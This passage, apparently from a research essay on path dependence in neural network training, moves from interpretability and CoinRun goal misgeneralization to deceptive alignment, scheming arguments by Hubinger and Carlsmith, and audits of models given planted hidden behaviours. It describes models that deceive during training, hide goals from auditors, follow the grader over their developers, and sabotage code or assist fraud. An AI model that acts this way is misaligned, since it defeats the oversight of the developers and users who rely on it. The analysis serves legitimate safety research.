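Lubana and colleagues also tested whether later training could remove a network's reliance on the box. They trained networks on data in which 60% of the pictures had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without it. They used either ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate or a method that pushed the network across a loss barrier and made its average internal activity for each class similar with and without the box.

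| Test pictures | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after crossing a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the correct position, but a different picture | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, a high score means that the network relies on the box instead of the picture. A developer who tested only pictures without the box would see almost no difference between the two methods, even though only the second removed the effect of the earlier training. A high learning rate could also change the mechanism, but it may damage useful features.

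### Several explanations of one network

When two networks seem to use different algorithms, the difference may come from the analysis. Suppose a network must answer yes when exactly one of its inputs A and B is on. It has four hidden units:

1. A or B is on.
2. A and B are both on.
3. A is on and B is off.
4. B is on and A is off.

The output is half of (unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 + unit 4), and an output above 1/4 counts as yes.

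One analyst removes units 3 and 4 from a network, finds that every answer is still correct, and concludes that the network computes "either, but not both". Another removes units 1 and 2 from the same network, also finds every answer correct, and concludes that it checks the two ways in which only one input can be on. If the analysts had studied two identical training runs, they might have reported that the runs learned different algorithms.

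In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on simple logical functions. They could list every candidate explanation because the networks were so small, and they found that explanations were often not unique. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Something similar may have happened with the task of rearranging objects. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues, but described a different algorithm, which sorts the rearrangements into groups instead of multiplying matrices. Since the training conditions were the same, the two teams probably disagree about how to describe the networks, not about what different runs learned.

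Automated methods can also give different results when researchers rerun them on the same network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a more stable method. In 40 repeated analyses for each of 100 image classes, any two circuits for the same class shared more than 95% of the parts found in either. But the circuit a stable method finds may not be the only explanation. In the logical example, a method that always kept units 1 and 2 would be perfectly stable and would always miss the other explanation.

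A study of path dependence should therefore analyse each network several times and compare the variation between analyses with the variation between training runs. It should also test whether explanations found in one network fit the others. In the example, this would show that both explanations fit both runs.

### Traces of the starting weights

Two networks that compute the same function can still learn differently from the same data. Testing their outputs before this training cannot reveal the difference. In the earlier example with two weights, a and b, the networks (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both output their input unchanged. If both then train on an example whose correct output is twice the input, the first small step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second, so the second initially learns about twice as fast.

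Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, may be a more striking example. A "teacher" language model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out everything except the numbers and train a "student" model on what remains, and the student sometimes acquires the trait. They did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

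A short calculation suggests why the starting weights matter. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the number task differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η · JᵀJΔ. The part of this step that points along Δ is proportional to

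Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, even though the data have nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and nothing guarantees the direction. Reordering the student's hidden units beforehand would not matter, because gradient descent treats every order alike.

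Different base models differ in more than their initial weights, but Cloud and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with small networks and handwritten digits. Using images of random noise, they trained a student network only to imitate extra outputs of the teacher that did not stand for any digit. The student could then recognize more than half of real digits, but only if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher.

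In language models, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The "rank" of the addition limits how complex the change can be. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training, and in 50.4% after training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. The rate was 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. At rank 512, it was about 10% even with those instructions. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

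These results limit what one can conclude from the calculation, which covers a single small step and does not show whether the movement will be large enough to change the student's behaviour. The trait may also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits share part of the signal, and that the effects become more specific as training continues.

The digit experiment is the strongest evidence that initial weights can leave a trace that ordinary tests miss. Researchers can look for such traces by giving two trained models the same further training and comparing how they change. If the models gave the same answers beforehand but their answers now differ by more than those of repeated runs from the same model, the original training left a difference that the earlier tests missed.

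## The learned objective as an outcome

Alignment researchers care most about the learned objective because two runs that learn different goals may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. It is also the hardest outcome to measure, partly because researchers use "goal" and "objective" to mean at least three different things.

### Three definitions

On a behavioural definition, the learned objective is the goal that best predicts a system's choices across altered situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a system takes through a maze or game. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device with fixed reactions. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable, one can then ask which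 goal is likeliest:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the goal was beforehand, and P(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take this path. The researchers tested the method on artificial paths in a small grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route.

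Under an internal definition, the objective is a target, represented inside the network, that drives its planning. Researchers can test for one by editing the representation and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In one middle layer, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activity that correspond to the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese's position too.

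Under a dispositional definition, a system's objective is what it would do given a real opportunity, such as a chance to commit fraud unnoticed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Behavior in a test scenario is evidence about this disposition only if the model would act the same way given a real opportunity.

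Two runs can match on one definition and differ on another, as these imaginary pairs show:

| The two runs | Behaviour in tests | Internal target | Given a real opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both game agents always reach the coin, one by tracking its position and the other through a large set of learned reflexes. | Same | Different | Same |
| Both accounting assistants plan for higher profit, but a learned aversion to fraud would stop one of them. No test offers a chance of fraud. | Same | Same | Different |
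| Both assistants would take money if they could, but only one recognizes tests and behaves well in them. | Different | Same | Same |

### CoinRun

The best-known example of an ambiguous goal comes from CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right end, next to a wall, so an agent that seeks the coin earns the same reward as one that runs to the end.

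Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

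"The end" is ambiguous too, because the agent could be heading for the wall or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The same training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin.

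Langosco and colleagues state that the behaviour was consistent across multiple random seeds, which suggests a small spread between runs. They do not estimate the spread, and they give neither the number of seeds nor results for individual runs.

Consistency across seeds can mislead, because seeds that agree on one choice can disagree on another. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, and other seeds gave a similar result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents in a simpler maze with a black background and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

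Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of the competent agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A study with 20 seeds would almost certainly miss an outcome this rare.

### How to measure path dependence in CoinRun

To measure spread, a researcher could train 100 CoinRun agents that differ only in their seed. Each would then play 1,000 levels with the coin placed where an agent running right would miss it. The outcome y_s would be the share of levels in which agent s fetches the coin. Because the number of levels is limited, even two agents with identical tendencies would differ, by at most about 1.8 percentage points on average. A larger average difference would show that the runs had learned different tendencies.

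Measuring response requires a change during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. But they mixed these levels in throughout training, so the runs' data still differed at the end, and the result shows dependence on the recipe. A test of path dependence would copy each run early on and train one copy with randomly placed coins for 4 million steps, or 2% of training. Both copies would then finish training on levels that all have the coin at the end. A third copy could get the randomly placed coins in the last 4 million steps instead, to test whether timing matters.

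Measuring persistence requires checkpoints, which the researcher could save every 10 million steps. The researcher could then give each checkpoint the same test and calculate how much of the variance in the final y_s its score explains. Early agents often die before they reach anything, so they may miss the coin only because they play badly. The test should therefore count only levels that the checkpoint can finish when the coin is in its usual place.

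Training a CoinRun agent takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so the 100 runs for measuring spread would take about 3,000 hours. Training an agent on the simplified maze takes about 40 minutes, so 100 runs would take about 67 hours.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Knowing everything an agent does in its training environment would not settle what its goal is. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal. There are always many, including the function that gives every outcome a reward of zero, which makes every policy optimal.

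Less trivial alternatives also exist. Take any reward R and add a term that depends on the agent's position:

R′ = R + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the positions before and after a move, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ can assign any number to each position, except that it must be zero at the end of the game. Over a whole route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting position. The total reward for every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best route stays the best. An agent that is rewarded for approaching the coin and penalized for moving away can behave exactly like one that is rewarded only for the coin.

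This ambiguity is harmless, because the two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also prove that other differences between rewards can have no effect on behaviour until the environment changes. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time and in a pit half the time, and the game then ends. One agent values each landing at 1, while the other values the ledge at 2 and the pit at 0. The jump is worth 1 on average to both, so if waiting is worth 1.5, both wait. In a new level where every jump reaches the ledge, the first agent still waits, but the second jumps.

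The general theorem is stronger. If an action has different effects in the new environment, then for any value we choose, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly gives the action that value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing the agent in several environments reduces this ambiguity.

More environments help only if one knows how the agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a system by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

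p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin might be competent and want to reach the end. It might want to avoid the end and always choose the worst action for its own goal. Or its planner might ignore the goal, in which case the goal could be anything. All three explanations predict the same moves in every level, so observing more of the agent's behaviour cannot distinguish them.

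Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the description length, so the competent agent and its reversed version are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than some absurd ones. This argument is only semi-formal, because complexity depends on the description language. They conclude that an observer must make assumptions about rationality that don't come from the data.

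This is less of a problem for path dependence, because comparing two runs requires only that the researcher make the same assumption about both. If both CoinRun agents are competent, and one fetches the coin while the other runs past it, they have different goals. The assumption of competence can still be wrong, since the second agent might have the coin as its goal but fail to recognize it away from the wall.

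Evidence from inside the network can help with such cases. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid towards a goal square. They decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity, which included its own position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Researchers can therefore check whether a bad move by such an agent would have been sensible if its map were right.

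### When behaviour matches on every training input

Developers can resolve the ambiguity in CoinRun by moving the coin. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger imagines training varied enough to resolve every such ambiguity, so that a model can do well only if it understands exactly what its developers want. An aligned model and a deceptively aligned one would then have the same understanding and give the same answers.

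If half the seeds of some recipe produced aligned models and half produced deceptively aligned ones, the spread in objectives would be 0.5, the maximum. If an early intervention cut the share of deceptive runs from 50% to 10%, the response would be −0.4. If each run's objective were settled by the halfway point, someone who could read it from a checkpoint at that point would gain one full bit of information about the finished model. Path dependence of the objective is well defined here, but comparing the models' answers on the training inputs would not detect it, because all three quantities would be zero.

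Whether this case shows path dependence also depends on how the objective is defined. If the objective is whatever best predicts behaviour on the training inputs, the two kinds of model have the same objective, so there is no path dependence in the objective. Their objectives differ only if the definition refers to the models' internals or dispositions, or to their behaviour in situations beyond training.

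Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help, because Hubinger's definition of training includes everything up to the point where a catastrophic action becomes possible. Until then, a deceptive model has a reason to behave well. But a real model might deceive imperfectly, and a behavioural test could expose it if it mistook a staged opportunity for a real one. The difference between a deceptive model and a non-deceptive one must also exist somewhere inside the network.

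### Audits of language models

To measure hidden objectives in language models, researchers usually start by planting one, so that they know the right answer. Marks and colleagues worked on such audits in 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three AI agents that automate parts of the work and that uncovered hidden goals in tests.

The largest of the later studies discussed here is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, producing 56 models. Another language model then investigated each one and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone,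 and in 58.0% with a tool that generated many opening texts for the model to continue.

The results depended heavily on the tool. Four of the models deferred too readily to users. The investigator detected this in 17 of 64 audits through conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated tester. For four models with a behaviour concerning animal welfare, adding the transcripts reduced successes from 60 to 37. If researchers audited two training runs with different tools, they could easily mistake a difference between the tools for a difference between the runs.

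How a behaviour was trained also affects how visible it is in a network's internal activity. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that showed the same planted quirk 71% of the time, one of which had lost much of its ability to chat normally. When the researchers translated activity in the middle of each network into words, words related to the quirk appeared more often for the undamaged model. Someone using an internal measure could therefore conclude that two runs had different objectives when training had merely damaged one of the models.

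Detecting overt bad intentions seems to be easier. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which makes them very different from Hubinger's deceptive model. The sample is also so small that a method that caught only 37% of such models would have a 5% chance of catching all three.

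*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a single small add-on meant to make models report their own planted behaviours. The researchers train it jointly on many models with known behaviours, then test it on models held out from that training. All the models are fine-tuned from the same base model, so comparing separately pretrained models would probably require a new add-on for each.

A more basic limitation of planted objectives for studying path dependence is that the developers train every run to have the planted objective, so these audits provide little evidence about which objectives would arise by chance.

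*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a test closer to moving the coin in CoinRun. A model might pursue what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and during training the two usually coincide. The researchers separate them by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, then checking whether its choices follow the grader or the users and developers. They tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The checkpoints often followed the grader, and did so more often as the run progressed.

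In this run, an early checkpoint would have understated the later tendency. Persistence requires that the runs with the strongest tendency early in training also end with the strongest tendency. A single run cannot show whether this holds, or how much the tendency varies between runs.

There is some evidence that the learned objective changes with the training recipe. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) found that models trained on the same preference data expressed different values depending on the preference-learning algorithm.

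No study appears to have measured language models' learned objectives across repeated, independent training runs. *AuditBench* includes 16 audits for each model and set of tools, but only one model for each combination of behaviour and training method, so it measures variation between audits rather than between seeds. The emergent misalignment studies that use several seeds compare the models' behaviour, not their objectives.

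A direct test would start 20 reinforcement learning runs from one checkpoint, with different seeds and a grader that always agrees with the developers. Researchers would then measure reward-seeking in each finished model. They would need to repeat the measurement several times per model, because the fine-tuning used to change the model's beliefs could give varying results.

### A profile of tendencies

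Present models may not have a single objective to measure. Even the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied apparently had a goal that depended on the situation. In some mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it went to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the point where the two routes separated, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

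Language models also sometimes pursue things that don't serve their assigned goal. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, their agent picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. *Propensity Inference* (2026) examines how 12 features of a situation, including threats, oversight and conflicting goals, affect the behaviour of 23 language models. The researchers also assigned the models various goals, whose effects were more alike within a model family than between families but otherwise hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduces *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) with the question of whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

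If there is no single objective, the natural outcome to compare is a profile of tendencies:

Y = (y₁, y₂, …, y_k)

Each y_j is how often the model takes a certain action in situation j, and the distance between two runs is the average absolute difference across the k situations. Two runs can have the same overall score even when they behave differently in each situation. Suppose one CoinRun agent fetches half of the nearby coins and half of the distant ones, while another fetches every nearby coin and no distant ones. If half the coins are nearby, both agents fetch 50% overall, but their rates differ by 50 percentage points in each situation.

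The drawback is that a profile is only off-distribution behaviour on a chosen set of probes. A deceptively aligned model could have the same profile as an aligned one in every situation it recognized as a test. A profile also doesn't explain why the tendencies go together, and explaining this is the main reason to speak of objectives. A goal inferred from some situations should also predict what the system does in others.

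Researchers can test whether a trained network has a single objective by fitting two models to its choices in half of the situations, one that assumes a single goal and one that lets the goal vary with context. If the single-goal model predicts choices in the other half equally well, researchers can report that goal as the run's objective with little loss of information. The result may differ between seeds, with one run pursuing the coin almost everywhere and another switching between the coin and the wall. In that case, the degree to which a network has a single objective would also be path dependent.

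## Which kind of path dependence each alignment argument needs

Most alignment arguments about path dependence concern a model's learned objective or its behaviour off-distribution, but they rely on different quantities. For instance, a proposal to inspect models halfway through training relies on persistence, while a plan to copy another laboratory's recipe relies on a small spread between runs. People often support these arguments with evidence about a different outcome, such as test scores.

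### Good proxies or knowledge of training

In the high path dependence half of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all understand exactly what their developers want and do equally well in training. An internally aligned model has the same goal as its developers. A corrigibly aligned model's goal is to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal.

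The argument then follows the order in which the model learns things:

1. Early in training, the model picks up proxies, which are rough goals that tend to go along with reward. A CoinRun agent might learn to head right.
2. Gradient descent improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world together, because each brings diminishing returns.
3. At some point, the model comes to know that it is in training and what the training rewards. Its proxies are still imperfect, so it now knows more about the developers' wishes than it acts on.
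4. Gradient descent closes this gap with the easiest change available. It could replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what the developers want, but a slightly wrong pointer keeps costing performance. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal is easier. A model that wants gold coins for ever has a reason to behave perfectly now and collect its coins later.
5. Performance no longer depends on what the long-term goal is, so the gradient stops changing it.

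If the proxies had become perfect before step 3, deception would not have improved performance. Hubinger considers this order extremely unlikely for a complicated goal, partly because most early gains come from understanding the world.

In the deceptive alignment argument, the source is the order of learning and the outcome is the model's objective. The argument needs the objective to respond to that order, so a run that learns perfect proxies before knowledge of training must end differently. It also needs the result to persist after step 5. It does not need the outcome to vary across seeds. If knowledge of training comes first in every run, every run ends with a deceptive model, and the yes/no outcome has zero spread. The content of the goal could still vary, with one run producing a model that pursues coins and another producing a model that pursues stamps.

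If ordinary runs all end deceptive, a checkpoint provides zero bits of information about the outcome, so sampling those runs could not confirm this persistence. A researcher would have to change the order deliberately, by training two copies of the model on the same examples. One copy would learn about its training before the researcher corrects its proxies, and the other would learn about it afterwards. Both would then go through the same remaining training. If they ended with the same objective, the order would not have mattered, at least in that recipe.

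Hubinger mentions one exception to step 5, which is that regularization can still change a goal that has no effect on performance. In the two-weight network that Das and colleagues analysed, a weight penalty erased the trace of the initial weights because the changes it made did not raise the loss. Nobody knows whether such a penalty would change a long-term goal or only shrink the weights that store it.

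Another objection concerns an earlier step. A commenter under the talk doubted that the gap in step 3 would open, because if the model's picture of the training goal improves as a result of the model already using that picture as a target, its knowledge and its goal improve together.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), agrees with Hubinger that the order of learning is crucial but expects a different order. Wheaton argues that long-term goals and awareness of being in training are very unlikely to appear during pretraining, and that deception is very unlikely if a model understands its intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed. Wheaton's reassuring conclusion therefore needs the same pairing as Hubinger's worrying one, and evidence that the order of learning has no lasting effect would weaken both.

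### Carlsmith on the path to scheming

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (2023), Carlsmith explicitly assumes that the order in which training builds different kinds of model can have a lasting influence on the result. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual minibatch procedure, and a schemer is a model that plays along in training to gain power for its own ends later.

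He also describes two cases in which the arguments would be irrelevant. Training might first produce a schemer and then gradually turn it into a model that simply seeks reward, since seeking reward directly takes less reasoning. Or it might first produce a reward-seeker and then gradually turn it into a schemer, because schemers can have simpler goals.

In one of Carlsmith's two stories, a model develops an ambitious long-term goal for reasons unrelated to scheming, perhaps because the goal correlates with good performance. Once the model understands its situation, the goal gives it a reason to scheme. Developers could try to train such goals away before then, but they may not think to test for every goal or know when the model starts to understand its situation. A model pretrained on text may already be close to that point, and the goal could also appear later.

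This story requires persistence from the moment scheming begins. It is compatible with any spread, since such a goal might appear in every run or in one run out of ten. The proposed remedy also requires that training against the goal early on still has an effect at the end of training.

In the other story, a model that now understands its situation has a goal that does not yet earn the maximum reward, and gradient descent changes it to the nearest goal that does. Carlsmith doubts this mainly because gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which must improve the reward. Going from "gold coins in this episode" to "gold coins for ever" may not improve the reward until the change is complete, in which case the gradient would never point that way.

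If gradient descent can make the change, the result depends on which suitable goal is nearest. So many goals could motivate scheming that one of them is probably close by. Carlsmith compares this to a neighbourhood with a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. The comparison fails if all the Chinese restaurants are on the same distant street. Schemers' goals might be clustered like this, because they all require the model to care about what happens after the episode. Earlier training will also have pushed the model towards the intended goal. If it has learned to collect round gold things, correcting that goal to gold coins may be a smaller change than extending it to cover all of time.

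This argument starts from whatever goal the model has at a particular moment, but it may be less path dependent than that suggests. If there were a schemer's goal close to every starting point, the starting point would affect what the schemer wanted but would hardly affect whether the model became a schemer. It has a large effect on whether the model schemes only if some starting points are closer to an aligned goal, and then what developers do beforehand matters a great deal. Carlsmith leaves open which kind of goal training would produce, and finds the combined case for scheming "fairly worrying".

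### Does the step-by-step argument fail if paths converge?

One reader of Hubinger's talk did not see why reasoning about the steps of training should become less useful when path dependence is low. The reader argued that if the five steps are sound, gradient descent takes them in either case. The reply was that when path dependence is low, gradient descent could pass through a deceptive model and still reach an aligned one.

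The objection holds for an analysis that follows training to the end, because a correct account of every step predicts the final model whether or not other training paths would lead to the same one. The reply is a problem only for an analysis that stops early on the assumption that nothing important happens afterwards.

Hubinger's argument stops early, but step 5 gives a reason for stopping there. If that reason is sound, every run could produce a model that becomes deceptive early and stays deceptive, with zero spread between runs. Agreement between runs is therefore no reason to discard the step-by-step argument. The argument would fail if something late in training removed the early structure. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* illustrates this possibility with a diagram in which two competing features seem to settle the outcome until a later component destroys them both.

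### When only the finished models count

In the low path dependence case, Hubinger compares the three kinds of model without considering how training would build them. All three need the same knowledge of the world and much the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in how much information it takes to specify their goals. An internally aligned model has to store the developers' whole goal, and a corrigibly aligned model has to store a reliable pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model can store any simple long-term goal and work out from it how to behave during training.

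Suppose the developers' goal takes 50 bits to write down and the simplest long-term goal takes 20. If training halves the probability of a model for each extra bit, it favours the deceptive model by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. Hubinger also makes this point with a counting argument, in which there is essentially one internally aligned goal, several adequate pointers, and a huge number of long-term goals that would lead to deception.

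A bias towards fast computation would disfavour the deceptive model, which has to reason each time that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger doubts that this bias will be enough. Networks just large enough to fit their training data tend to do worst on new data, so developers have reason to build larger ones, where speed matters less.

This reasoning can predict the result only if the probability of each objective is the same whatever route training takes. It is not enough for every run to reach the same loss or give the same answers on the training data, because all three kinds of model are assumed to do so.

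The argument needs changes in the order of learning to have almost no effect on how likely each final objective is. It also needs a separate premise that the bias of training favours deceptive goals. It does not need every run to end with the same objective, though Hubinger describes low path dependence that way. If the formula gave deceptive models a probability of 90% and aligned ones 10%, two runs would disagree 18% of the time, and the warning would still stand.

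### Counting functions and counting programs

Belrose and Pope (2024) attack that separate premise in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that the same reasoning leads to an obviously false conclusion. A network that generalizes must give specific answers on new inputs, while one that has only memorized its training data can give any answers. There are far more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new inputs.

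One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible input-output tables has about 430 million digits. A table chosen at random from those that fit the 992 examples would get only about one in 20,000 of the other sums right, but the trained network generalized to new sums.

Real networks can fail this way. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Because the loss was different, the experiment shows that bad solutions exist nearby, but not that training with the ordinary loss would reach them by another route.

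Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" makes any event 50% likely. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Hubinger replied in the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the parody counts the wrong things. In his example of fitting points that lie on a line, many programs draw the same line, even though there seems to be only one way to draw it and many ways to memorize the points. Consider all programs of exactly 100 bits. If drawing the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw it. If memorizing the points takes 60 bits, only 2^40 programs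 do that, including every arbitrary way of continuing beyond the points. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization.

It also turns the counting argument into the simplicity argument, since simple rules leave more bits free. Steven Byrnes made this point in a later comment, calling the two arguments two sides of the same coin. Hubinger added that he would gladly count a real network's weight settings instead, but that nobody understands them well enough. Belrose and Pope saw no reason why conclusions about idealized computers should apply to neural networks.

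The parody works against anyone who counts functions or goals and treats each as equally likely, but it does not refute Hubinger's version. That version is now an empirical claim that more of the weight settings training is likely to reach belong to deceptive networks than to aligned ones. No measurement supports this claim. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of the argument as expecting the more numerous kind "absent any strong reason" to expect the other. Gradient descent's bias towards solutions that generalize could well be such a reason.

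CoinRun came up in the same discussion. Placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of training levels was enough to make the agent pursue coins much more often, even though astronomically many strange goals would also fit that training set. But Byrnes notes that CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme. If a model can scheme, every long-term goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training, so further examples no longer rule out the wrong goals.

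Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a goal as a separate component, and see a goal as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. If they are right, the learned objective is not an outcome separate from behaviour across situations, and researchers could test whether it depends on the training path by using a wide enough range of probes. Hubinger's argument, however, requires a fact about the model that its behaviour in training does not determine.

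### Inspecting and correcting a model early

Hubinger suggests examining a model's proxies before it becomes deceptive, because the model is not yet acting to defeat the inspection. Hebbar and Hubinger give the example of a method that can confirm that a model answers questions honestly, but only if the model is below a certain level of intelligence. The developer then needs the honesty to persist as the model gets smarter.

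This is a claim about persistence, with the model's objective or mechanism as the outcome. The inspection also has to come late enough to predict the finished model and early enough for the method to work. If the objective settles only after the model has learned to hide things, no point in training meets both conditions.

A developer using a new training recipe may not know which objective it produces, even if every seed produces the same one. An early check could then reveal the objective, although it would provide zero bits across runs because the objective doesn't vary between them. For this purpose, the more useful figure is how often a property found at the checkpoint is still present at the end of training.

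The evidence so far is thin. *PolyPythias* could not predict final performance from partial runs, but a model's performance is different from the objective it learns. The reward-seeking results for OpenAI's o3 are more relevant, but they come from a single run.

Correcting a model early works only if the effect on its behaviour or objective lasts. Hebbar and Hubinger worry that adversarial training (training on inputs designed to make the model fail) might produce only "shallow patches" that later training erases. The texture experiment by Park and colleagues is an example of this in image classifiers.

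The correction also has to change the model in the intended direction. Hubinger expects that if developers catch a model being deceptive and train it to stop, the easiest change for gradient descent is to make the model more cautious about when it defects. The correction would then have a large, lasting and harmful effect, so a large distance between corrected and uncorrected models is not evidence that the correction works.

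Recent work on pretraining offers some support for early corrections. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) concludes that pretraining data shapes a model's dispositions. It also reports that its interventions lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most four percentage points. The effect on dispositions would count as path dependence only if it persisted after the models went through identical later training.

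### Trusting another run, or choosing among several

Suppose one laboratory trains a model that turns out well, and another copies its approach. The second laboratory can rely on the first one's result only if the spread in objectives is low and the objectives respond little to all the small differences between the two recipes. A single success is weak evidence of either. If 95% of runs of a recipe went badly, the first laboratory would have had a 5% chance of a good result on its only attempt.

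Training runs that differ only in their random seed can all give the same result even when a small change to the training recipe would reverse it. A commenter under Hubinger's talk attributed image networks' reliance on texture to training on small random crops, which rarely contain a whole shape. The commenter said that networks trained on larger crops reliably learn to use shape. If so, training a hundred seeds with small crops would not have revealed that crop size mattered.

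Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that a second laboratory might notice if it copied a training recipe badly, because its model would also be less capable. This assumes that alignment and capabilities depend on the same details of training. The 100 copies of BERT are a small-scale counterexample, since they performed almost equally well on familiar data but very differently on some unfamiliar sentences.

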